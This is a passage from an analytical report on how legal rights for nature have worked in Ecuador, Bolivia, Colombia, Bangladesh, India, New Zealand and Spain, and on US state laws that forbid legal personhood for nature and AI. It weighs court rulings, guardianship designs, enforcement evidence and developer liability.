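The provincial court had already ruled for the municipality in 2019 on the right to consultation, which might have been enough to protect the forest, but ENAMI and Cornerstone were still operating in the forest when the Constitutional Court ruled more than two years later. A ruling about consultation also lets the government issue the permits again once it has consulted residents properly, whereas the 2021 ban would still apply after that consultation.

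The Court also found violations of the human rights to water and to a healthy environment, and a determined court might have reached the same result from those alone. But Ecuadorian lawyers told Kauffman and Martin that conventional environmental law had never gotten mining concessions in fragile ecosystems cancelled, and probably could not have. César Rodríguez-Garavito, the founding director of the NYU project, takes a similar view of the right to a healthy environment in Inside Climate News' *Ecuadorians to Vote on Constitutional Rewrite, Possibly Gutting Rights of Nature*, though he is a leading advocate of nature's rights, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat. The same interview contains better evidence from the other side. Some business people wanted to recast nature's rights as a human right to a clean environment, and some mining officials wanted a new constitution without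 them. They would have had little reason to want these changes if they thought both kinds of right restricted them equally.

It is also uncertain whether anyone would have built a mine, because exploration doesn't always find a deposit worth mining. The ruling certainly ended the exploration, but it may not have prevented a mine, so the researchers may be too confident that the forest would otherwise have ended up like its neighbours.

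Nature's rights most likely turned a temporary obstacle into a permanent ban because the judges appointed in 2019 took those rights seriously. Other judges were less willing to apply them. In 2022, the provincial court of Loja refused to protect the Fierro Urco wetland because it was not a forest, although the Los Cedros precedent covers any ecosystem at risk of severe harm.

### Forests, mines and oil in the rest of the country

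A country can save one forest and still lose more forest elsewhere. *Large differences between observed and expected Ecuadorian deforestation from 2001 to 2009* (Calvas, Castro and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much forest Ecuador would have lost if landowners had responded only to markets. In the model, groups of land managers compare the profits they expect from forest, pasture, crops and other uses, and gradually shift their land towards a mix that would satisfy them reasonably well however prices and harvests turn out. Calvas and colleagues fitted the model to the 1990s and compared its predictions with satellite data. The figures for 2010 to 2022 below come from subtracting the 2001 to 2009 figures from the total.

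| Period | Loss expected from markets alone | Observed loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2009 | 6,590 km² | 3,720 km² | −44% |
| 2010–2022 | about 5,400 km² | about 5,800 km² | about +8% |
| Whole period | 12,000 km² | 9,540 km² | about −20% |

Over the whole period, Ecuador lost about a fifth less forest than the model predicted. This is weak evidence that the constitution protected forests, because all of that difference arose before 2010, when the constitution had existed for little more than a year. Calvas and colleagues suggest other causes, including local conservation reforms that began in 1997, and the emigration and shortage of credit that accompanied the country's switch to the US dollar in 2000. They conclude that markets appear to have driven deforestation from 2010 onwards.

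Nature's rights may still have had an effect. The model captures the combined effect of everything except markets, so new dams and mining concessions may have cancelled out gains from conservation. Farming is the main cause of deforestation in Ecuador, whereas the best-known lawsuits concern mines, dams and roads. Most of the successful lawsuits also came late in the period. But if the constitution had led landowners across the country to clear much less forest, some trace should have appeared after 2010.

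Mining has meanwhile continued to grow. According to central bank figures in *El duro precio del extractivismo en Ecuador* (Ceballos, 2026), mining exports reached about $4.2 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before, and oil exports were worth $7.8 billion. Higher metal prices may explain part of the increase in mining exports.

The sharpest contrast with Los Cedros is Yasuní National Park, where the government has been slow to comply. In August 2023, nearly 60% of voters chose to end oil drilling in part of the park, and the Constitutional Court gave the government a year to dismantle the operation. The government instead proposed to continue until 2029, citing an "internal armed conflict". By May 2026, according to Cepeda-Hanley, it had closed 10 of the 247 wells. The order came from a popular vote rather than a lawsuit over nature's rights, but it bound the same state that owned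 the mining company in Los Cedros. Complying in Yasuní would mean giving up oil that the state was already producing, whereas the mine it gave up in Los Cedros might never have opened.

### Bolivia's unenforced laws

Bolivia passed national laws on the rights of Mother Earth in 2010 and 2012. In 2024, Inside Climate News' *Bolivia Has National Rights of Nature Laws. Why Haven’t They Been Enforced?* reported that nobody had managed to enforce them. The article cites a book by Kauffman and Martin, who blamed weak wording, a divided Indigenous movement and a government that relied on resource extraction to pay for social programmes.

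The last of these cannot explain the difference from Ecuador, because Correa's government also expanded oil and mining to fund its reforms. The wording and the state of the Indigenous movement are more plausible explanations. Ecuador's constitution gave ordinary people a clear right to sue. Indigenous communities and local governments used it repeatedly, even in the years when they usually lost, so they were ready once a more independent court was in place.

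Bolivia's fine for illegally clearing forest with fire is also tiny, at less than $20 a hectare, or about 2% of what Brazil charges for similar offences. Clearing forest raises the land's value by more than the fine, so a rancher could expect to profit from burning even if he were fined every time. Fires burned more than 10 million hectares of Bolivian forest, wetland and grassland in the first nine months of 2024. Drought contributed, so the size of the fine is better evidence of the laws' failure than the area burned, because such a small fine gave landowners no financial reason to stop burning.

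### The attempt to rewrite Ecuador's constitution

Daniel Noboa, Ecuador's president since 2023, saw the 2008 constitution as an obstacle to business and to his campaign against drug cartels. In July 2025, he dissolved the environment ministry, which had done little to carry out the Los Cedros orders, and gave its functions to the ministry of energy and mines. He then asked voters to approve an assembly to write a new constitution. On 16 November 2025, more than 60% voted no.

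Nature's rights survived, but the result is weak evidence of how popular they are. Cepeda-Hanley notes that opposition was strongest to Noboa's separate proposal to lift a ban on foreign military bases.

The government turned to ordinary legislation. On 26 February 2026, the National Assembly voted 77 to 70 for a law that replaces environmental licences for mining projects with "simplified authorizations". Indigenous and environmental groups filed several challenges in the Constitutional Court in March and April, and one coalition asked the court to suspend the law in the meantime. The challenges were still pending in mid-2026. If the law stands, a community like Cotacachi will have less time to find out about a mine and fewer official decisions to contest.

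People who bring such cases have also come under pressure. In April 2026, an electoral tribunal fined the environmental group Yasunidos, a party to one of the challenges, $18,000 over a $10 discrepancy in the accounts of its Yasuní campaign. Buitriago (2026) reported in *Ecuador* that the Constitutional Court left fines on two of the group's members in place in September. Paz Cardona (2026), in *Ecuador*, described a military presence in Las Naves, where residents oppose a mine, and prosecutions of the mine's opponents. The constitution relies on volunteers to enforce nature's rights, so a government that deters volunteers can weaken those rights without repealing them.

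## Rivers as legal persons in Colombia, Bangladesh, India, New Zealand and Spain

Colombia, Bangladesh, India, New Zealand and Spain each made rivers or a lagoon legal persons and, unlike Ecuador, named guardians for them. The guardians range from an alliance of river communities in Colombia to a small commission under the shipping ministry in Bangladesh. If the guardian's design determines whether legal status changes what polluters do, comparing these cases should show it.

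### The Atrato in Colombia

The Atrato flows through the rainforest of Chocó, where Afro-descendant and Indigenous communities depend on it for food and transport. Gold and copper mining, much of it illegal, has polluted the river, and researchers have found unhealthy levels of mercury and lead in fish and in children. Four community organisations sued the state in 2015 for failing to control the mining. They lost in the lower courts, but in November 2016 the Constitutional Court held that the river, its basin and its tributaries have rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration. It ordered the government to clean up the river, end illegal mining, study the effects on people's health and fund this work.

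The Court first planned for two guardians, one from the state and one from the communities. The communities objected that one person could not represent the whole basin, so they set up a body of 14 guardians from seven organisations, which now shares the role with the environment ministry. The Stockholm Environment Institute interviewed five people in Colombia, including state and community guardians, and found that the community guardians had changed how some officials worked. Meetings now take place in the basin, timed partly by a calendar of farming cycles and local customs. Inside Climate News reported that one community guardian said one of the main achievements was that institutions no longer decide matters "from a desk in Bogotá".

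These guardians control no budget, though, and can take part only with the limited support the state gives them. Several agencies took 18 months to two years to receive formal notice of the ruling, understand it and start proper talks. More than 30 state institutions share the work, and none is clearly in charge. The ministry adopted a clean-up plan in 2019 that runs until 2040, and revised it in 2025 because the first version was too ambitious to carry out.

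Mining has meanwhile spread, and one interviewee estimated that it had affected about 50,000 more hectares of the basin since the ruling. One fund allocated about $2.2 million to restore 300 hectares, and another about $5.2 million to restore close to 7,000, where work is still under way. If all of it succeeds, the restored area will be about a seventh of the newly damaged area, so the interviewee's estimate would have to be about seven times too high for restoration to be keeping pace.

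The ruling gave the state few new ways to act against the people doing the damage. In Los Cedros, the court could end exploration by cancelling the permits of two known companies, but the illegal miners on the Atrato have no permits to cancel. The state has to find and remove them, in a region with a long history of armed conflict, and the Court gave that task to the defence ministry. According to the community guardians, the ministry has relied on force and made little effort to discuss alternatives with small-scale miners, for whom mining is a traditional livelihood.

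Mining grew as the price of gold rose steeply, which would have attracted miners anyway, so mining might have spread even further without the ruling. But the interviews contain no example of a mining operation that stopped because of it.

The election of Abelardo de la Espriella as Colombia's president in June 2026 may make enforcement harder, because he favours more mining and fossil fuel production. A 20-article bill introduced in Congress that summer would give the country's river rulings a national legal framework, according to International Rivers' *Environmental and social organizations welcome the introduction of Colombia’s river rights bill* (2026). The bill's supporters want it to create the institutions that the Atrato ruling left out.

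### Every river in Bangladesh

Bangladesh went further on paper in 2019, when the High Court Division of its Supreme Court made every river in the country a legal person. The case concerned illegal building and dumping along the Turag River in Dhaka. Under the judges' 17 directives, polluters and "river grabbers", people who build on or fill in rivers, were to lose access to bank loans and the right to stand for election. Government agencies would need a certificate from the National River Conservation Commission, the rivers' new guardian, before starting any project in a river.

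One of the industrial companies in the case appealed in 2020. The Stockholm Environment Institute reports that the directives then became non-binding, while Inside Climate News says many were overturned. On either account, the rivers remained legal persons, but their guardian lost most of its power to act for them.

In 2022 the commission had 48 officers and a budget of about $400,000 for some 1,400 rivers, or less than $300 per river. When someone reports a violation, it sends the relevant ministry a letter recommending action. It cannot evict anyone, cancel an industrial permit or punish a polluter. Those powers belong to district administrations and the Department of Environment under older statutes, which the ruling did not change. The commission proposed a law in 2020 to strengthen its position, but that failed.

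The commission seems to have lacked independence as well as money. It ran a survey that identified 37,000 people and firms encroaching on rivers, at a cost of about $2.8 million, or seven years of its budget, but then decided not to publish the names. Publishing them would have cost almost nothing and required no power to punish, so the commission more likely held back because it was not independent enough to offend the people on the list. One interviewee also said that a clean-up of the Buriganga River ended after a leading official was forced out of the commission, allegedly under pressure from polluting industries.

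The ruling did contribute to evictions along the Turag, though its supporters probably didn't want them. It had ordered the removal of illegal structures from the river within 30 days, and a brief by the Stockholm Environment Institute (2026) describes implementation as narrowly focused on such evictions. Alison Dyke, a co-author of the institute's study, told Inside Climate News that officials saw people in informal riverside settlements as encroachers and polluters, and cleared them. Those residents had no representative on the commission. A guardian with weak powers may end up enforcing a river's rights mainly against poor families, because they are easier to remove than factories with lawyers.

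### Who pays when someone sues the Ganges?

Legal rights for rivers were in force in India for less than four months. In March 2017, five days after New Zealand's Whanganui Act, Uttarakhand's High Court declared the Ganges and the Yamuna to be living entities with fundamental rights, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of rights-of-nature laws (Kauffman, Haas and colleagues, 2026). The judges chose senior officials as guardians, including Uttarakhand's chief secretary and the head of the national programme for cleaning up the Ganges. The state government appealed, and in July 2017 the Supreme Court suspended the ruling. A suspension only stops a ruling from having effect while the appeal continues, though Kauffman and colleagues describe this one as "overturned".

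The Supreme Court gave no detailed reasons, so the state government's appeal is the best guide to what was wrong with the ruling. One objection was that both rivers flow through several states, but a court in one of them had put that state's officials in charge.

The other objection was that a legal person can be sued as well as sue. If the Ganges flooded and people drowned, their families might claim damages from the river, and the ruling did not make clear whether the guardians or the state government would have to pay. The river had no money or property of its own, so a family that won in court would seek payment from someone else, most obviously the officials whom the court had just appointed as guardians. Those officials and their government therefore had good reason to resist the appointment.

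This problem comes from giving an entity all the rights and duties of a legal person when its supporters need only some of them. The court could have let the rivers sue through a guardian without making them liable for floods. Or it could have said who would pay, but a court cannot easily commit a government's budget. A parliament can commit that money, as New Zealand's had just done.

### The Whanganui and its existing users

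New Zealand's Act on the Whanganui River makes the river's guardian, an office called Te Pou Tupua, responsible for the river's liabilities, though its members don't have to pay personally. The Act also excludes some liabilities for the riverbed that the Crown transferred to the river, and leaves others with the Crown. The University of Oxford's *Rights of Nature* credits these clear rules on liability, guardianship and money with making the law workable.

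The money came from a settlement of historical claims by the Whanganui iwi against the Crown. It included NZ$80 million in financial redress, NZ$30 million for a fund to improve the river's health and NZ$1 million to set up the legal framework, according to the Whanganui Chronicle. Te Pou Tupua administers the fund, but it must distribute the Crown's contribution as competitive grants. It can meet its own costs from the income on that contribution or from other donations. At an assumed return of 4% a year, the full NZ$30 million would earn NZ$1.2 million annually, more than Bangladesh's commission had for all its rivers.

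The settlement let companies and farms keep their resource consents, the permits to take water or discharge into it, and let state-owned and partly state-owned companies keep their existing rights. This matters most for Genesis Energy, whose Tongariro hydropower scheme diverts water from the river's headwaters. The Act did not require Genesis to return any of that water. It also gave the company a seat on the group of up to 17 members that writes the river's strategy, alongside iwi, councils, conservationists and others.

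Te Pou Tupua, the river's guardian, may have more power over new projects on the riverbed than over those that affect only the water. Building on the bed, for example to install a bridge pier, may require the guardian's consent, because the river now owns the parts of the bed that used to belong to the Crown. Taking water or discharging into it doesn't require that consent. The guardian can only object, even to a polluting discharge, though the authority deciding on the permit may treat it as an affected party. An early NZ Herald report described the first practical tests of the Act as the removal of power lines over the river and a change to the permit for a cycle bridge.

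Two researchers have asked people around the river what the Act changed. For a master's dissertation, *Legal personhood of the Whanganui Awa*, Ireland (2021) interviewed seven people. A conservation official gave the example of putting up a sign at a fish-spawning site. Previously, the department would have checked with the council and probably gone ahead, but now it would design the sign with local Māori. Two planning consultants said they now approached hapū (Māori subtribes) before designing a project, whereas they would once have considered affected people at the end. They had also arranged for hapū to monitor work on site, including erosion control and fish rescue.

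Others reported less change. A farm consultant who had spent 35 years planting trees and protecting waterways said the legislation had not changed decisions about that work. One tour operator pointed out a gap in the rules, which is that permits to run trips on the river often pass to the new owner when a business is sold, and the new owner may never speak to local people about them.

The clearest changes were among people who deal with permits and public land. This makes sense because officials have to account for the river's status in writing, and consultants who want permits have to supply what those officials need. But there were only seven interviews, none with a hydropower company or a factory. The dissertation is good evidence that procedures changed, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone polluted less.

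Raffaele Sindoni, a doctoral student at Yale, has since interviewed about 40 people, including farmers, foresters, councillors and environmental lawyers. Te Ao Māori News' *Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River's legal personhood* (2026) reports his preliminary finding that the most important effect so far is a slow cultural shift. Officials are reconsidering what they owe the river, and some farmers are rethinking how they use their land, sometimes reluctantly. Stone hoped for this kind of change, in which people come to value a thing for itself once it has rights. The shift may eventually reduce pollution, but interviews cannot show by how much, and people who agree to be interviewed probably care about the river more than their neighbours do.

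### The Mar Menor in Spain

The Mar Menor is a saltwater lagoon on Spain's Mediterranean coast, next to intensively farmed land. Nutrients in the water fed algae until, in 2016, the lagoon became what people called a "green soup". Fish and crustaceans died in large numbers in 2019 and again in 2021. Police discovered a hidden network of illegal wells and desalination plants, and 79 agricultural companies are accused of using it to extract groundwater and discharge nitrate-rich brine. Citizens proposed a law through a popular initiative, and in September 2022 parliament made the lagoon and its basin a legal person, the first ecosystem in Europe to become one.

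More than fifty members of parliament from the right-wing party Vox challenged the law, arguing among other things that it was too uncertain and that the national parliament had exceeded its powers over environmental protection. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in November 2024, with a dissent (Tribunal Constitucional, *Sentencia 142/2024*, 2024).

The law created three committees to represent, monitor and advise on the lagoon, but they took longer to set up than the challenge took to resolve, and did not start work until 2025. The lagoon received a tax number and a bank account that May, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor. Within months, the president and secretary of the representative committee had resigned, Murcia Today reported in *Resignations shake newly formed Mar Menor oversight committee*. *La personificación jurídica del Mar Menor* (2025), a critical study of the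 law, argues that the new bodies overlap with existing regional ones and so perpetuate the fragmented administration they were supposed to fix.

In August 2023, a judge investigating discharges of mining waste summoned the lagoon's representatives, although they were not yet operating. The judge offered the lagoon the role of private prosecutor, which in Spain allows a victim to bring charges alongside the state. The law also lets environmental groups and municipalities appear for the lagoon, so its access to court did not depend entirely on its official guardian.

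By 2026, the lagoon had representatives in trials. An environmental association acted for it against a farmer accused of dumping 70,500 cubic metres of nitrate-rich water, according to Andalucia Today's *The Mar Menor makes history with its own representatives in court*. In May, six groups and four municipalities appeared for it in a case against a businessman from two farming companies, described in Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Spain criminal court case*. He is accused over discharges of more than 162,000 cubic metres and faces a requested sentence of seven years in prison and €506,137 in damages. The court adjourned without setting a new date because the main expert witness was ill.

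The penalties can be small, as a case that ended in August 2026 shows. Murcia Today's *San Javier farmer jailed for dumping brine into the Mar Menor* (2026) reports that a farmer admitted dumping 20,300 cubic metres of brine from an unlicensed desalination plant. He received a suspended 15-month sentence, a €900 fine and a nine-month ban from farming, and had to pay €6,900 in compensation.

| Case | Discharge | Compensation | Per cubic metre |
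|---|---|---|---|
| Plea agreement, August 2026 | 20,300 m³ | €6,900, agreed | €0.34 |
| Trial adjourned in May 2026 | 162,000 m³ | €506,137, requested | €3.12 |

The amount requested in the May case is about nine times higher per cubic metre, but a court may award much less, and a defendant who admits guilt usually gets better terms. The €6,900 also went to the Spanish state and the region of Murcia. Stone's third test requires the remedy to benefit the injured thing, so by that test the lagoon was not yet being treated as a rights holder in that case, even though it had a bank account by then.

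None of these prosecutions can show that the law changed how farmers behave, because the discharges took place between 2015 and 2017, before the law existed. The prosecutions began with an ordinary police investigation of ordinary crimes. Murcia Today's *Second conviction for polluting Mar Menor with illegal desalination waste* appeared before the lagoon first had its own lawyers at a trial, so prosecutors could evidently win without them. The law provided extra prosecutors, who may ask for more and may be less willing to settle.

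The state of the lagoon is also hard to attribute to its legal status. The environment ministry, MITECO, announced a €484 million restoration programme in November 2021, ten months before parliament passed the law, and raised the budget to €675 million in 2024. If the water improved, that money would be the most obvious cause. Signs from 2026 are mixed. Regional crews were still clearing biomass from one of the beaches in May. Parts of the lagoon turned bright green in August. The local council attributed the colour to tests during sewer works and said it was harmless.

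The lagoon's ordinary legal protection may now get weaker. In September 2026, Murcia's regional assembly agreed to consider changes to its 2020 law on the lagoon, which sets rules and penalties for polluters. The conservative Partido Popular proposed the changes, which would lower the penalties, according to Calvo and Almagro's *El PP debate rebajar las sanciones del Mar Menor* (2026). The assembly will also decide whether offenders should lose public subsidies, according to Europa Press' *La Asamblea tramitará la reforma del PP* (2026). El Latido's *La Tutoría del Mar Menor exige información a las administraciones* (2026) reported that the lagoon's guardians opposed the reform at a meeting in October and again had to ask public agencies for information about their water management. The proposal was still before the assembly in early November.

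The lagoon's legal status in Spain does not extend to the European Convention on Human Rights. The lagoon's lawyers had claimed that the European Court of Human Rights endorsed that status. In October 2026, the court clarified that the lagoon cannot be a victim under the convention because it is neither a person nor a group of people, according to El País' *El Tribunal de Estrasburgo aclara que no ha avalado la personalidad jurídica* (2026).

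### Guardians or the state behind them

The Stockholm Environment Institute concludes that guardians who represent local communities are better placed than a purely administrative body to turn legal recognition into lasting practice. Its evidence supports this for meetings and plans. The Atrato's guardians got officials to come to the basin, while Bangladesh's commission left out riverside communities, and some of them lost their homes. But the evidence doesn't show that representative guardians are better at controlling polluters, since illegal mining spread under the most representative guardian of the five.

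Differences within Colombia also count against guardian design as the main explanation. The same 14 community guardians dealt with every part of the state, yet the environment ministry cooperated with them, the defence ministry largely acted independently, and local governments tended to see the ruling as a burden on their budgets. These different responses must have had other causes, such as what each agency wanted and could afford.

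| Waters | What the guardian can do | Regulation already in place | Change in conduct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrato | Influence plans, without a budget | Weak against illegal miners | Some officials consult communities; mining has spread |
| Rivers of Bangladesh | Advise ministries | Powers split among 35 agencies | Evictions of riverside residents |
| Ganges and Yamuna | Nothing since July 2017 | Not tested | None, because the status was suspended |
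| Whanganui | Object to some water permits and perhaps block works on the riverbed | A working permit system | Officials and consultants involve Māori earlier; existing users carry on |
| Mar Menor | Join prosecutions | Active police and prosecutors, after years of illegal pumping | More parties in court; no known change by farmers |

Existing regulation explains more of this pattern. The Whanganui's status affects decisions because people already needed a permit to build or discharge anything. The Mar Menor's lawyers could join prosecutions because police had already found the illegal wells. Neither guardian had to build an enforcement system from nothing, whereas Bangladesh's commission would have had to.

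But a capable state is not enough either. Spain had police, courts and environmental laws the whole time farms were pumping brine towards the Mar Menor. New Zealand's permit system was in place well before 2017, but the consultants in Ireland's study changed the timing of their talks with hapū only after the Act. Legal status seems to have made a difference there, mainly to the procedure developers and officials follow.

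The guardians' powers and money probably matter more than who they are. The Stockholm Environment Institute's brief lists four things that need funding: monitoring, coordination between institutions, restoration and legal action. Governments have mostly paid for restoration. That money goes through state programmes in Colombia and Spain, and to competing applicants in New Zealand, so very little of it helps a guardian take a polluter to court. In Stone's example of the mill, the mill was still better off polluting when the guardian won only every other year. A guardian who can rarely afford to sue would have even less effect.

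These five cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributes. The Mar Menor offers the best chance of a fairer test, because 79 companies are accused of similar conduct as a result of the same investigation. Lawyers for the lagoon have joined some of the trials, but other trials ended before they could. If the courts impose clearly higher damages in the trials its lawyers joined, for equally serious discharges, the lagoon's legal status would be the most likely reason. Whether higher damages deter other farmers would depend on how often inspectors catch polluters.

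## The Lake Erie Bill of Rights and the state laws that forbid new legal persons

The Whanganui, the Atrato and the Mar Menor got their status from a national parliament or a constitutional court. In the United States, most laws giving rights to nature come from towns and cities, which have only the powers their state allows them. Toledo, Ohio, gave rights to Lake Erie in 2019, and a federal court struck the law down a year later. Several states have since passed laws to prevent similar measures, and some of these also rule out personhood for AI.

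### Toledo's vote and the farm's lawsuit

After years of algal blooms and drinking-water emergencies, Toledo residents collected more than 10,000 signatures to put a Lake Erie Bill of Rights on the ballot. According to Legal Planet's *Six Things to Know about Rights of Nature*, over 60% of voters approved it at a special election in February 2019. The bill became part of the city's charter and gave the lake and its watershed the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". A corporation accused of violating that right would not count as a legal person and could not raise any defence against the law. The state of Ohio could not infringe the lake's rights.

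Drewes Farms, which fertilises fields in the lake's watershed, sued the city the day after the vote. In February 2020, a federal court held that the law was too vague, because the US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires that people be able to work out what a law forbids. Fertiliser that runs off fields feeds the algae, but the charter didn't specify how much farmers could spread before they stopped the lake from flourishing. The court also called the city's attempt to override state law a "textbook example of what municipal government cannot do".

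Ecuador's wording is just as general, but it is part of the national constitution, so judges had to interpret it. In the Aquepi case, they worked out how officials could measure the limit. Toledo's wording had to satisfy a higher constitution. The city could instead have set a clearer, numerical limit on fertiliser, but it would probably have applied only inside the city, and most of the farms are outside.

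The vote may still have had a political effect. Around the time of the ruling, Ohio's governor announced H2Ohio, a funded water-quality programme whose early work focused on the Toledo watershed. Legal Planet suggests that such campaigns can win over the public even when they lose in court. But the water emergencies had already given the governor a reason to act, so the timing is weak evidence that the vote caused the programme.

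### Eighty local laws and no known enforcement

Tamaqua, a small borough in Pennsylvania, passed the first American law of this kind in 2006, two years before Ecuador adopted its constitution. Legal Planet counted more than 80 by late 2024, all of them local. Courts had upheld none of the laws that were challenged. Liebman notes that most remain untested, and neither source mentions anyone enforcing one against a polluter. Some companies may have chosen to drill or build elsewhere because of an untested law, but that would leave no court record.

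Bringing a case can also be risky for the lawyer. When a lawyer argued in court that the Colorado River should be a legal person, the state attorney general's office threatened to seek penalties under a rule against baseless lawsuits. By contrast, a court had invited Colombia's community guardians to act, though they were short of money.

### How states responded

A state can block such town laws through pre-emption, which means adopting a state law that overrides local ones on the same subject. In its 2019 budget act, Ohio's legislature also barred anyone from suing on behalf of nature or an ecosystem in the state's main trial courts.

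In 2020, the Florida legislature barred local governments from recognising legal rights for any plant, animal or body of water. Residents of Orange County were seeking rights for the Wekiva and Econlockhatchee rivers at the time. Both houses passed the ban unanimously, but it was one provision in a large act on water quality. Liebman points out that this makes it hard to tell how much legislators cared about it.

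Washington followed the same pattern. Voters in Everett gave rights to the Snohomish River in November 2024. Three months later, state representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill against legal status for nonhuman entities, in response to what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

These reactions support one part of the no-effect prediction, that opponents will block a new status. Farmers and builders who lose a local vote can appeal to the state legislature, where they may have more influence. The same tactic would work against a city that gave rights to AI systems, but not against a state legislature that wanted to grant them.

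### Idaho and Utah

Idaho passed the first nonpersonhood statute, a law that forbids treating listed things as legal persons. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, told a committee in 2022 that nobody in Idaho was seeking rights for such things and that her bill was "proactive". She said the farming industry had raised the issue because it feared rights for animals would interfere with its business. Her examples from other states were an orangutan that had been granted personhood abroad before arriving in Florida, and a Texas brothel that planned to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman calls the sponsors' examples apocryphal.

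Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". Humans are animals and companies are arguably inanimate, so the bill could have unintentionally threatened the personhood of both. A second draft added the word "nonhuman" and protected companies and other entities that Idaho already recognised. The House passed it by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5. Since 1 July 2022, AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" have been ineligible for personhood in Idaho.

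Utah's governor signed a more detailed statute on 20 March 2024. Under it, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven categories, including AI, bodies of water, weather and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature itself. The ban covers the rights and obligations of human beings and those of other legal persons, so it rules out giving AI a legal status like that of a human or a company.

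AI was a side issue in Utah too. The sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, complained that environmentalists were using personhood "as a weapon", and campaigners for the Great Salt Lake opposed him. One of them cited a poll in which 60% of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to the lake. Senator Michael Kennedy replied that the legislature could give the lake a right to function without making it a person. That fits Kurki's view of personhood as a bundle, but the statute doesn't specify how many rights the lake could have before it counted as a person.

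The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, challenged Utah's law in January 2025, arguing among other things that the law breached the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May, holding that a court could not decide the dispute, and did not rule on whether the law was constitutional.

### Laws written with AI in mind

In 2023, North Dakota's legislature considered a ban on legal personhood that would have covered even corporations. Liebman traced the amendments and found that legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023), however, described the result as a ban on AI personhood.

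Tennessee also used a definition, excluding AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the word "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's summary of the enacted version. The bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026). The law firm Orrick gives the law's effective date as 23 April 2026.

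| State | Date | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force 1 July 2022 | Forbids personhood for AI |
| North Dakota | Became law in April 2023 | Defines "person", without a ban on granting personhood |
| Utah | Signed 20 March 2024 | Forbids all state and local bodies to grant or recognise personhood for AI |
| Tennessee | In force 23 April 2026 | Excludes AI from the word "person" in state law |

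At least two states therefore forbid AI personhood outright, or three if Tennessee's definition, which names AI, counts as a ban. The Regulatory Review's figure of at least nine, from June 2026, includes states where legislators had only introduced a bill. Legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri considered bills that copied Utah's list of eleven categories, which includes both AI and weather.

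Sponsors of the newer bills talk more about who will take the blame when AI causes harm. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". He also believes that only humans bear the image of God. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. He wanted to prevent companies from blaming their systems for accidents.

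The Idaho and Utah sponsors were conservative Republicans, and Liebman connects their bills with a religious view of human uniqueness. But the worry about blame isn't confined to one party. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, proposed a law that would deny AI legal personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

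Many of these bills have stalled. Oklahoma's House approved Maynard's bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* records no final passage. Ohio's bill went to a House committee in September 2025. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that the state was unlikely to adopt any AI regulation before the legislature's December deadline.

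### What changes for a developer

The four laws in force place no new duties or penalties on developers. An Idaho company that sold a defective AI product in 2021 was liable under ordinary product and negligence law, and it would be today. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for itself failed even though no such statute applied. A developer in Idaho now has no obvious reason to spend more on safety than one in a state without a ban, and most large developers are based in California anyway.

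These laws do rule out one future defence, since a Utah court could not let the maker of Chesterman's self-driving car shift its liability to the car, however capable the car became. The bans would therefore stop the liability-shield prediction from coming true in its most direct form, in which the AI system itself takes on the debt. They would also prevent AI systems from gaining the legal status that the AI-incentive prediction depends on. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a blog post on Ohio's bill, mentions a possible safety argument for denying that status, which is that personhood could let AI systems accumulate resources and power.

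Even in Utah, a company that wants to limit its liability can put its AI system into an ordinary subsidiary. The subsidiary is a legal person and the AI is its property, so this doesn't breach the state's statute. Ohio's bill would go a little further by barring AI from leadership positions, but a company could appoint a human director who approved whatever the AI recommended.

Some proposals would change liability directly. Missouri's Senate Bill 859 would hold developers and owners responsible for direct or indirect harm from their AI systems. It would also let courts make a parent company pay for its subsidiary under certain conditions, according to LegiPlex's *Missouri 2026 Regular Session*. A firm like the electricity trader's owner would then have a reason to pay for the safeguard. Ohio's bill would require developers to prioritise safety in their designs, but, as Ehrett noted, it would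 also shield parent companies in most cases. Both bills deny personhood to AI but would give parent companies opposite incentives, so the ban itself can't determine how much care a company takes.

The laws might affect conduct indirectly by discouraging people from taking AI welfare seriously. The Regulatory Review compares them to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred a federal health agency from using its funds to promote gun control. The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96%. The analogy is weak because Congress controlled that agency's budget, whereas these states don't fund the developers' welfare research. The Idaho and Utah laws don't prevent a company from treating its systems well, and after they passed, Anthropic committed to preserving its models' weights.

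### Could a legislature change its mind?

The Regulatory Review's main objection is that these laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new science. It cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. A ban that expired after ten years would still stop companies from blaming their software during that time, and legislators would have to vote again to renew it. The objection is strongest against the Ohio and Missouri bills, which declare AI nonsentient as a matter of law, while the Idaho and Utah statutes make no claim about consciousness.

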